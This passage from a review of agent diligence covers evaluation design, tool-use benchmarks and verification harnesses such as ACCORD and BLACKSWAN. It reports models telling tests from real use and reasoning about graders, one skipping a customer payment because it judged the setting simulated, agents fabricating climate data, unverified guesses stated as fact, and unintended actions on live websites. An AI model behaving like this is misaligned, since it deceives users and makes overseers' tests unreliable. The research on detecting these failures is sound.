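Under the earlier, simpler assumption that both versions are equally hard, the agent skips the check in 58 of the 100 changed tasks. About three of those would have failed even with a check, so missing checks caused about 55 errors. The table compares this agent with three others that also succeed 95% of the time when they look. This agent's rate of needless checks is an assumption.

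| Agent | Needed checks made | Errors caused by missing checks, per 100 changed tasks | Needless checks |
|---|---|---|---|
| The agent in the example | 42% | 55 | 30% |
| Never looks | 0% | 95 | 0% |
| Always looks | 100% | 0 | 100% |
| Looks only when it should | 100% | 0 | 0% |

An agent that looks at everything would get a perfect score if an evaluation reported only the first two numbers. Cheng and colleagues used a measure for calculators and search engines that covers both missed and needless calls. Testing agents in changed environments would extend that measure to facts about a real system.

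The evaluator also needs both the trace and the scores. An agent can send a query and ignore the answer, as one agent trained on Freebase did. Judging by its trace, such an agent would seem to have made every needed check, but its score would still fall when its guess was wrong.

Some of Anthropic's tests already use part of this design. Anthropic reports that Opus 5 scored close to the maximum on the command-line test that includes a teammate's faulty example. In another test, the model investigates a failing job, and confusing evidence could lead it to take a healthy machine out of service. Opus 5 reached the right conclusion on every problem in that test.

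But leaving the machine alone is the right answer to every problem in that test, so a model that never acts would get full marks. Anthropic notes that Opus 4.7 scored higher than Mythos 5 because it was more hesitant, not because it investigated more thoroughly. Adding an equal number of problems with a faulty machine would distinguish hesitancy from thorough investigation. The command-line test has a similar gap because the teammate's example is always wrong, so it can't measure whether the model wastes time checking good examples.

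High scores on such tests may not carry over to real work. Anthropic calls its diligence tests "toy" evaluations and warns that they are much shorter than the sessions in which Claude is most likely to cut corners. Mythos 5 got only one question wrong in a test that required tracing code across several files, but the review of its everyday use found 41 unverified guesses stated as fact.

An evaluator should also grade what the agent does after it finds a problem. In a test with flawed data, Anthropic gave models a script that counted missing ages as zero. With 2 of the 42 ages missing, this lowered the average from about 37 to 35.24. Opus 4.8 and Mythos 5 both found the problem and disclosed it. Opus 4.8 fixed the average and explained that this went slightly beyond the request. Mythos 5 left the average at 35.24, called the zeros a "convention" and offered to change the script.

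### Tools without a manual

A model can sometimes succeed without looking because it remembers how a popular service works. Hallinan, Venkatesh and colleagues (2026), in *OpaqueToolsBench*, reduce this advantage by hiding what the tools do. Their benchmark has three kinds of task:

- Function calls: the agent has to complete a simple request, such as calculating an area, with functions that have meaningless names and little or no documentation.
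- Chess: at each turn, the agent chooses one of several chess programs to pick its move. In one version the programs differ in strength, and in another each is good at a different stage of the game.
- Search: the agent answers hard questions with unlabelled search tools that each cover a different kind of document.

Hallinan and colleagues tested GPT-5 and GPT-5-mini with no documentation, with correct documentation, and with their own method, ToolObserver. In ToolObserver, the agent attempts tasks, a second model reads the traces and rewrites the tools' descriptions, and the agent tries again. For chess and search, the second model also receives feedback on how well the practice attempts went. The table gives the results for GPT-5.

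| Task | What the percentage measures | Little or no documentation | Descriptions learned by trying | Correct documentation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chess, four specialist programs | Turns with the best program | 23.5% | 40.1% | 64.4% |
| Chess, three levels of strength | Turns with the best program | 24.9% | 29.1% | 100% |
| Specialized search tools | Correct answers | 18.1% | 21.9% | 22.5% |
| Specialized tools plus a general one | Correct answers | 21.8% | 22.1% | 27.8% |

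Trying the tools helped, but unevenly. In the last row, Hallinan and colleagues' method closed only 0.3 of the 6.0 percentage point gap, or about two questions out of 747, though they call this a significant part. Learning which chess program is strongest also proved difficult, because a single move doesn't show how strong a program is and the move's benefit may appear only many turns later.

The clearest improvement was in the function calls. When the agents had real descriptions but no information about the inputs, they repeatedly called the functions without inputs and completed none of the tasks. After ToolObserver rewrote the descriptions, they completed up to 86% of the tasks, compared with 95% when they had correct documentation.

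In the initial failure, the agents made real calls and received real responses, but they didn't work out what to change. A low score on this benchmark therefore doesn't prove that an agent failed to look, because the benchmark measures the ability to learn from observations more than the inclination to seek them.

The improvement doesn't measure that inclination either, because ToolObserver makes the agent try again whether or not it would have done so on its own. To test the agent's own habits, an evaluator could give it a few optional practice calls and count how often it uses them before answering. But an unfamiliar tool gives the agent an obvious reason to experiment. It might explore a function with a meaningless name and still assume it knows how a shop's order service works.

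A bad tool description can be worse than none. A competing method, which tests each tool separately, described the strongest chess program vaguely and the second strongest more clearly. Hallinan and colleagues report that GPT-5, given these descriptions, always chose the second strongest. Many evaluations count reading documentation as a check, but here it led the agent to the wrong tool.

### Models that recognize a test

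All these tests assume that an agent behaves the same way in tests as in real use. The UK government's AI Security Institute asked Claude models to tell real sessions from synthetic copies. Anthropic reported that Opus 5 was right 95% of the time, Mythos 5 88% and Opus 4.7 72%, compared with 50% for guessing.

Opus 5 rarely mentioned that it might be in a test unless asked. It did so in 9.8% of the institute's main test runs, which concerned sabotage of safety research rather than skipped checks. The institute says it is unclear whether models can act on such a suspicion without stating it, though there is some evidence that they can. So an evaluator can't rule out the problem by searching the trace for the word "test".

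Anthropic found that Sonnet 5 mentioned being evaluated much more often than earlier models did, but that this had only modest effects on its behaviour. Other results suggest that thinking about being evaluated may affect models' reports to users. When Anthropic suppressed Mythos 5's internal representations of a grader, the model communicated differently in coding tasks. Anthropic also found signs that Opus 5, during an expense audit, reasoned internally about a grader that neither the instructions nor its own output had mentioned.

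This could bias a diligence test in either direction. A model that suspects a trap may check facts it would normally assume, and so look more careful than it usually is. A model that thinks its surroundings are simulated may take less care because it expects no real consequences. Anthropic reports that in a simulated vending-machine business run by the testing company Andon Labs, Fable 5 reasoned that it could skip paying a customer "since customers are part of the simulation anyway".

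If the obvious answer is wrong in every task, a model can do well by distrusting everything that seems easy. Mixing in tasks where the obvious answer is right removes that clue, so the model has to look to find out which kind of task it has.

An evaluation can start from real sessions. To study destructive actions, Anthropic took internal coding sessions in which a Claude model had done something destructive, cut each record just before that point, and let other models continue. An evaluator could do the same with sessions in which an agent made a claim without checking it, and count how many models look before making the claim.

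The choice of sessions can make such a comparison unfair. Anthropic found that models were more likely to act destructively when they continued their own sessions, because those sessions had been selected for that behaviour, so it averaged the results over sessions from several models. After the cut, another model simulated most of the tool results, so an agent might still notice that the session was no longer real.

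## What makes agents check the real system first?

Agents check more reliably when the software around them builds a check into every action that changes something. Instructions also help, but they are better at controlling how many checks an agent makes than which ones. Two systems, ACCORD and BLACKSWAN, pause an agent before it changes anything and query the environment for signs of a mistake. On a benchmark of everyday apps, ACCORD raised the share of completed tasks by up to 21 percentage points and BLACKSWAN by up to 34, although BLACKSWAN made tasks up to nine times as expensive.

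Developers can also penalize unsupported claims and unnecessary tool calls during training, or train the model on recorded outputs from real systems. Most people who use an agent can't retrain it, so they need methods that work with the model as it is.

### Instructions to look

Adding a sentence to the prompt is easy, but it gives only coarse control over tool use. In *LLM Agents Already Know When to Call Tools*, Sun, Liu and colleagues (2026) tested six open models on 18 kinds of task, each with easy and hard versions. An easy task might ask for the capital of France, while a hard one might ask about something the researchers had invented, which a model could learn about only from the tool. The prompts ranged from requiring tool use to forbidding it.

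By default, the models called tools too often. Llama-3.3-70B made 1,482 calls on 750 easy tasks. Telling models to use tools only if necessary changed almost nothing, and telling them that tools were expensive removed useful calls along with useless ones. Having models reason about whether they needed a tool further reduced needless calls on easy tasks, but the two Llama models stopped working properly. Llama-3.1-8B's accuracy dropped from 79.5% to 31.2% because it said it would call tools but never produced a valid call.

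The researchers wrote most of those prompts to reduce tool use. Instructions to inspect the environment have worked better. In *ACCORD*, Jiang, Qian and colleagues (2026) tried some on AppWorld, a benchmark with nine simulated apps, such as email and shopping, that hold an invented user's data. A task counts as complete only if the final result passes every test.

An instruction to inspect actual content instead of guessing it raised GPT-5-mini's completion rate from 63.7% to 69.6% on the normal tasks and from 42.0% to 54.2% on a harder set. An instruction to survey the apps before starting, used alone, lowered the rate on normal tasks to 61.9%, a difference of about three tasks. With both instructions, the rate was 72.0% on the normal tasks and 60.4% on the harder set.

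Jiang and colleagues explain that when an agent surveys its environment early, it collects facts before it knows which ones will matter. By the time it needs a fact, it has taken many other steps, and the survey may have missed that fact.

### A signal inside the model

Sun and colleagues also found a way to make better use of what a model already registers about its own limits. Cheng and colleagues had shown that a probe on a model's hidden states could decide when to call a tool better than the model did. Sun and colleagues' method turns such a probe's prediction into a suggestion:

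1. The researchers run each training task without tools. If the model fails, they label the task as needing a tool.
2. They train a probe to predict that label from the hidden states at the last token of the prompt, before the model writes anything.
3. In use, the probe gives a probability p that the task needs a tool, and the software compares it with a threshold τ.
4. If p is below τ, the software starts the model's response with "I can solve this directly without using a tool." Otherwise, it starts the response with "I need to use a tool for this question."
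5. The model continues from that sentence, and can still do the opposite.

In pairs of tasks where only one needed a tool, the probe gave that task the higher probability 89% to 96% of the time, depending on the model. The next table compares the method with three of the prompts, showing the average change from default behaviour across the six models. Changes in accuracy are in percentage points.

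| Method | Tool calls per task | Accuracy on all tasks | Accuracy on hard tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Only if necessary" | −0.06 | −1.0 | −1.9 |
| "Use sparingly" | −0.46 | −8.4 | −11.1 |
| "Use sparingly", with reasoning first | −1.00 | −19.7 | −29.3 |
| Probe and opening sentence | −0.48 | −1.7 | −0.8 |

The probe removed 38% of the calls. Telling the models to use tools sparingly removed about as many but reduced accuracy five times as much. A developer can also adjust τ gradually, whereas each prompt gives one fixed result. The Llama models often ignored the opening sentence, so the researchers also had to force the format of those models' responses.

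This is good evidence that a model can skip needless calls without losing much accuracy. It is weaker evidence that the probe gets models to make checks they would otherwise have skipped, because the models made fewer calls at every level of difficulty and the averages don't show whether the probe ever added any such calls. A lower τ should add some, since more doubtful cases would then get the sentence about needing a tool.

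The method also requires access to hidden states, which users of most commercial models don't have. It makes its decision when the model starts responding to a question, but an agent that assumes there is only one page of orders does so while writing code, with no question to trigger the decision.

### ACCORD: checking assumptions before a change

ACCORD checks the assumptions behind a change just before the agent makes it. A harness can detect that point, even though it can't detect every assumption.

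Jiang and colleagues first examined 30 failed runs by GPT-5-mini on AppWorld and 30 on ALFWorld, the household text game. They sorted the failures by whether the agent had the information it needed when it acted:

| Benchmark | Never acquired the information | Had it but acted against it | Other causes |
|---|---|---|---|
| ALFWorld | 8 | 20 | 2 |
| AppWorld | 11 | 10 | 9 |

In one AppWorld case, the user wanted a payment card deleted from every app. The agent deleted it from one app and assumed that no other app stored it. In other cases, the agent found the right note but, without reading it, wrote code for a format it had guessed.

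The counts are rough, since 11 failures in 30 runs are compatible with a true share anywhere from about 20% to 55%. On ALFWorld, a script labeled the information as never acquired whenever the agent hadn't seen enough of the objects it needed, even if the agent had searched hard for them. Still, the ALFWorld results suggest that making agents look is only part of the remedy, because agents often act against what they have already seen.

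ACCORD addresses both problems:

1. The harness sorts the available operations into those that only read and those that change something. In AppWorld, the type of web request shows which is which.
2. When the agent proposes a change, the harness holds it back.
3. A second model, the grounding agent, receives the proposed change, the task and the trace. It looks for evidence that the trace already contains, then runs read-only queries for whatever is missing.
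4. It approves or rejects the change. After a rejection, the agent receives what the grounding agent observed and drafts the action again.

For example, suppose a user asks an agent to order the items on an emailed checklist, but the shopping cart already contains three other items from earlier browsing. An agent that places the order without checking the cart buys those too. An agent that checks the cart first finds them before it spends any money.

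The full ACCORD system raised GPT-5-mini's completion rate on AppWorld from 63.7% to 78.0% on the normal tasks and from 42.0% to 62.6% on the harder ones. Claude Sonnet 4.5 gained 4.2 and 10.8 percentage points, respectively. On ALFWorld, GPT-5-mini completed 85 of 109 games with ACCORD and 77 without it. By the tenth change in a normal AppWorld task, the agent had made about 40 queries with ACCORD, compared with 24 without it.

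Jiang and colleagues attribute the improvement mainly to checking each change just before it happens, but their results suggest that much of it came from the instructions. On the harder tasks, agents given only the two instructions reached 60.4%, and adding the grounding agent raised that by only 2.2 points. On the normal tasks, the grounding agent added 6.0 points. Someone with a small budget could reasonably start with the instructions.

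When GPT-5-mini reviewed and revised each proposed change without making new observations, its completion rate on normal tasks fell to 60.1%. It often rejected actions because of wrong assumptions about the apps. Agents in earlier experiments also gained little from extra thinking.

### BLACKSWAN: looking for evidence against a change

A check can also fail if it looks only for evidence that an action is right. *Action Verification Through Conjecture and Refutation for Language Model Agents* (Oh, Heo and colleagues, 2026) presents BLACKSWAN, which looks for evidence that an action is wrong. The name comes from the philosopher Karl Popper's example that no number of white swans can prove that all swans are white, but one black swan disproves it.

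BLACKSWAN also holds back every change, and then has the same model go through three stages:

1. Expect: the model states what the action should achieve.
2. Suspect: it lists up to five specific ways the action could be wrong, such as a wrong record or an incomplete set. It ties each suspicion to part of the code or to the task's wording, and it can't run any queries yet.
3. Test: it runs read-only queries and marks each suspicion as confirmed, dismissed or impossible to settle without running the action.

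If even one suspicion is confirmed, the agent rewrites the action instead of running it. The agent gets at most three rewrites per step, and the third runs even if a suspicion remains.

Setting the suspicions in advance matters because a model that comes up with them while it looks tends to choose ones it can easily dismiss. Oh and colleagues tested this by changing two parts of the design separately. The table shows the share of harder AppWorld tasks each version completed.

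| What the model looks for | Writes its points down before testing | Forms them while testing |
|---|---|---|
| Ways the action could be wrong | 81.6% | 72.7% |
| Conditions the action requires | 76.0% | 72.6% |

Looking for errors helped only when the model wrote its suspicions down first. The version with neither feature still scored far above the plain agent's 48.0% in the main comparison, so much of the gain probably comes from the rest of the system. For instance, BLACKSWAN requires an agent to read an operation's documentation before calling it.

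### The same action under both systems

In one AppWorld task, the user asks whether they have returned a crescent wrench on Amazon this month or last month. The agent fetches all 33 returns and searches the product names for "crescent wrench". It finds none and proposes the answer "no".

ACCORD's grounding agent searched the returns again for names containing "crescent" or "wrench". It found a "Craftsman 8-Inch Adjustable Wrench" from the right month, noted that the name didn't include "crescent", and approved the answer.

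Under BLACKSWAN, the agent suspected that the adjustable wrench might be a crescent wrench under another name. It searched the shop's catalogue, which listed the wrench's type as "crescent wrench", and changed its answer to "yes", which was correct.

Both systems queried the apps, and ACCORD's query returned the relevant item. But the grounding agent still assumed that a crescent wrench would have "crescent" in its name, so its check relied on the same error it should have caught, like a test against an agent's own mock. This example comes from one run of each system, and Oh and colleagues chose it.

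Their broader counts show the same pattern. BLACKSWAN objected to the last action in 20.7% of failed tasks and 2.9% of successful ones. ACCORD objected in 1.8% of failed tasks and 4.1% of successful ones, so its objections at that stage didn't indicate failure. Under ACCORD's instructions, the grounding agent should approve an action when it can't determine whether the action is correct.

The next table compares the systems on two models. Its costs use the same token prices for both.

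| Model | System | Normal tasks completed | Harder tasks completed | Cost per harder task |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-27B | Plain agent | 72.4% | 58.4% | $0.047 |
| Qwen3.5-27B | ACCORD | 79.4% | 63.5% | $0.130 |
| Qwen3.5-27B | BLACKSWAN | 88.3% | 84.7% | $0.447 |
| GLM-5.3-Flash | Plain agent | 83.9% | 77.5% | $0.041 |
| GLM-5.3-Flash | ACCORD | 82.1% | 76.7% | $0.076 |
| GLM-5.3-Flash | BLACKSWAN | 91.1% | 83.5% | $0.363 |

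ACCORD's code wasn't public, so Oh and colleagues rebuilt it from the paper. Their version did better on the harder tasks with three worked examples in the prompt instead of one, reaching 71.9% with Qwen3.5-27B. BLACKSWAN's lead is therefore still large, but closer to 13 points than the 21 shown in the table.

The gains also vary by benchmark. On WebShop, a simulated online store, BLACKSWAN raised the success rate from 38.1% to 50.8%. On ALFWorld, the plain agent already succeeded 98.8% of the time, which left almost nothing to improve.

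A weak model can be bad at checking its own work. With Qwen3-4B, ACCORD lowered the completion rate on the harder tasks from 12.2% to 8.6%, while BLACKSWAN raised it to 27.6%.

Neither system can intercept a change that the agent never proposes, and omitted changes were the most common error under both. BLACKSWAN reduces them by having the model identify what it hasn't done yet before it ends the task. It left 16.1 required changes undone per 100 tasks, compared with 24.9 for ACCORD. The missing loop in the order export is this kind of omission, and comparing the finished file with the shop's order count would reveal it.

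### When a call's outcome is uncertain

Sometimes an agent doesn't know whether its action worked. Suppose it requests a refund for a customer and the connection times out. The shop may have processed the refund before the connection failed. If the agent guesses that it didn't and tries again, the customer may get two refunds.

Mansoor, Phadke and Rana (2026), in *Verified Tool Calls Improve LLM Agent Reliability Under Non-Atomic Failures*, put a check between the failure and the retry. The harness waits briefly, then reads the current state of the system:

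- If the intended effect is there, it reports success and doesn't repeat the call.
- If the effect is missing, it repeats the call.
- If the state is unclear, it waits and checks again.

Each call also includes an idempotency key, a code that stays the same when the harness repeats the call. A service that supports these keys carries out the request only once, however often it arrives. This prevents a duplicate change when the first one succeeded but isn't visible yet, so the check misses it.

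A developer has to define success for each kind of action, and the definition must cover the action's whole effect. Checking only that an invoice exists would not reveal that its amount is missing.

Mansoor and colleagues tested the method in 300 runs with a simulated system that produced timeouts, delayed updates and partial changes. They report significantly fewer duplicate actions and similar success rates. However, they had instructed the comparison agent to retry without checking and to leave out the keys, so the results don't show whether the method improves on what a good agent would do unprompted.

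### Checking a command without running it

A checker can detect some mistakes from the text of an action. *Look Before You Leap* (Althoubi, 2026) presents one for shell commands. Before a command runs, it tests whether the shell can parse the command, whether the program exists on the machine, and whether the program's help text or manual lists the options used. This usually takes less than 3 milliseconds and doesn't call a language model.

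On 9,930 commands for 482 programs, the checker caught 95.8% of the invalid commands and wrongly flagged 10.0% of the valid ones. The tests of syntax and program names caught half of the invalid commands with no false alarms. Every false alarm came from a working option that the checker had failed to extract from the help text.

The checker caught 91.6% of the invalid options, but this result is less impressive than it looks. Althoubi chose invalid options that were absent from the help text and manuals, which the checker also consults. The checker would therefore catch nearly all of them for any program whose options it could read, and it could read the options of 91.1% of programs.

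Four fifths of the commands in this benchmark were invalid, far more than a competent agent would write. If only 5% of an agent's commands were invalid, the checker would flag 4.8 invalid commands and 9.5 valid ones in every 100, so about two thirds of the flagged commands would be valid. Althoubi sensibly recommends blocking a command only for bad syntax or a missing program, and warning about unfamiliar options.

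Developers can also choose an action format that exposes wrong assumptions. Althoubi compared ways of specifying file edits. When edits used line numbers and the file had since shifted by one line, 99.1% of them damaged the wrong part of the file without raising an error. Edits that quoted the exact code to replace never did this. If the code had changed, the edit failed, so the agent would know to reread the file. However, small changes in spacing can also make a correct edit fail.

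These methods differ in whether they consult the live system, meaning the one the agent acts on, or only a description of it:

| Method | What it consults | Does it consult the live system? |
|---|---|---|
| Probe and opening sentence | The model's hidden states | No |
| ACCORD and BLACKSWAN | The trace, documentation and read-only queries | Yes |
| Check before a retry | The system's state after the call | Yes |
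| Shell check: syntax and program name | The machine's shell and installed programs | Yes |
| Shell check: options | Help text and manuals | No, only a description |

The shell checker has no information about the agent's goal. A command that runs the faulty order export has valid syntax, an existing program and correct options, so it would pass.

### Making tools fail openly

Agents sometimes invent data because a query failed and nothing forced them to stop. In *From FAIR to AWARE*, Kuznetsov, Pantiukhin and colleagues (2026) describe 28 incidents from four systems their group built for climate and Earth science. When downloads failed, agents generated random numbers and stored them in variables named like climate model output. In early development of another system, agents published made-up climate averages with high confidence and cited real datasets as the source.

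In *CMIP-Forge*, Pantiukhin, Shapkin and colleagues (2026) report that instructions in the prompt weren't enough to prevent code that ran but made no physical sense. So they added a software checker that reads the agent's code before it runs and blocks the code if a variable with a climate model's name, such as "awi_tos", gets its values from a random number generator.

In the other system, the builders banned synthetic fallbacks. A tool that can't reach its real source must return an explicit failure and name what is missing. In the shop example, an order service that times out should return a timeout error. If it returned an empty list instead, the agent could report that the shop has no orders.

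That confusion happened in one of the group's own systems. A software update broke the tool that searched the scientific literature, and the tool reported that it had found no relevant documents. The agent then answered without any. The builders found 28 identical errors when they later read the logs.

A tool can also return real data without reporting that some are missing. One tool saved its downloads for reuse but didn't record which months each file covered. When an agent asked for the whole year, the tool returned an old file that covered only June to August. Kuznetsov and colleagues recommend that tools list what the agent requested, what they delivered and what they left out.

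The random-number rule has since blocked code in practice, but nobody has measured how much these measures reduce fabrication. Kuznetsov and colleagues wrote a design report rather than running a controlled trial. They chose incidents to illustrate kinds of failure and warn that these can't be used to estimate failure rates. The random-number rule also depends on variable names, so an agent could evade it, even by accident, by calling the variable "data".

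I think an explicit failure is still worth adopting, because it takes little effort to add and makes an honest report easier. But an agent can still read the error and then invent a value, as the agent in the meta-analysis of weight gain did.

### What looking costs

On the harder AppWorld tasks, BLACKSWAN cost $0.40 more per task than the plain Qwen3.5-27B agent and completed about 26 more tasks in every 100, or roughly $1.50 per additional success. ACCORD cost less per task but added fewer successes, at about $1.60 each. With the stronger GLM-5.3-Flash, BLACKSWAN's cost per additional success rises to about $5.40, because the plain agent already completed most of the tasks. These prices are worth paying if a failed task wastes an hour of someone's time rather than a few seconds.

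Checks also slow the agent down. With BLACKSWAN, Qwen3.5-27B generated about six times as much text per task as the plain agent, so a user would wait several times as long even if every query returned instantly.

ACCORD and BLACKSWAN examine every change, from bank transfers to edits the agent could easily undo, so many of their checks are unnecessary. Under the rule for when to look, the harness should check thoroughly only when a change is likely to be wrong or hard to reverse. Neither team tested a selective version.

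A more thorough agent also reads more private data. ACCORD's grounding agent read the user's text messages and notes to check a single message about films. BLACKSWAN's instructions let the model log in to other apps if it needs evidence from them. AppWorld's users are fictional, but with a real account the agent would read someone's mail and send it to the company that runs the model.

Developers can limit this by narrowing the agent's access and having it make smaller queries. In the order export, the agent needs only the number of orders, so it can request one order per page and read the total in the header. This exposes one customer's details instead of 100.

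Querying a live system can also damage it. Read-only access prevents the most obvious accidents, and Kuznetsov and colleagues recommend it as the default, with human approval for actions that are costly or change something. But a request may only be assumed to be read-only. ACCORD and BLACKSWAN identify queries in AppWorld by the type of web request, and on a badly designed service, a request that should only read data can also change it. Thousands of queries that change nothing can still slow a shop's system down.

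Some questions also can't be answered with read-only access. For example, an agent can't find out whether a payment will go through without making it. When a suspicion can't be checked without acting, BLACKSWAN marks it as impossible to settle and lets the action run.

An agent can try the action on a test copy, but the copy will reveal the mistake only if it matches the real system closely. The test shop has only 40 orders, so it would never expose the missing loop. A copy of the real shop would expose it, but would also contain customers' details. A developer could replace the names and addresses while keeping all 2,350 orders and the limit of 100 per page.

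In some settings the agent can't have live access. In October 2026, Anthropic suspended live internet access for all its internal evaluations after it found that Claude had taken unintended actions on real websites. Any of those evaluations that involves a website now needs a recording, copy or simulation of it. Evaluators can still compare this stand-in with real responses before they use it. The agent can query the stand-in as it would the real site, and report which of the two it checked.
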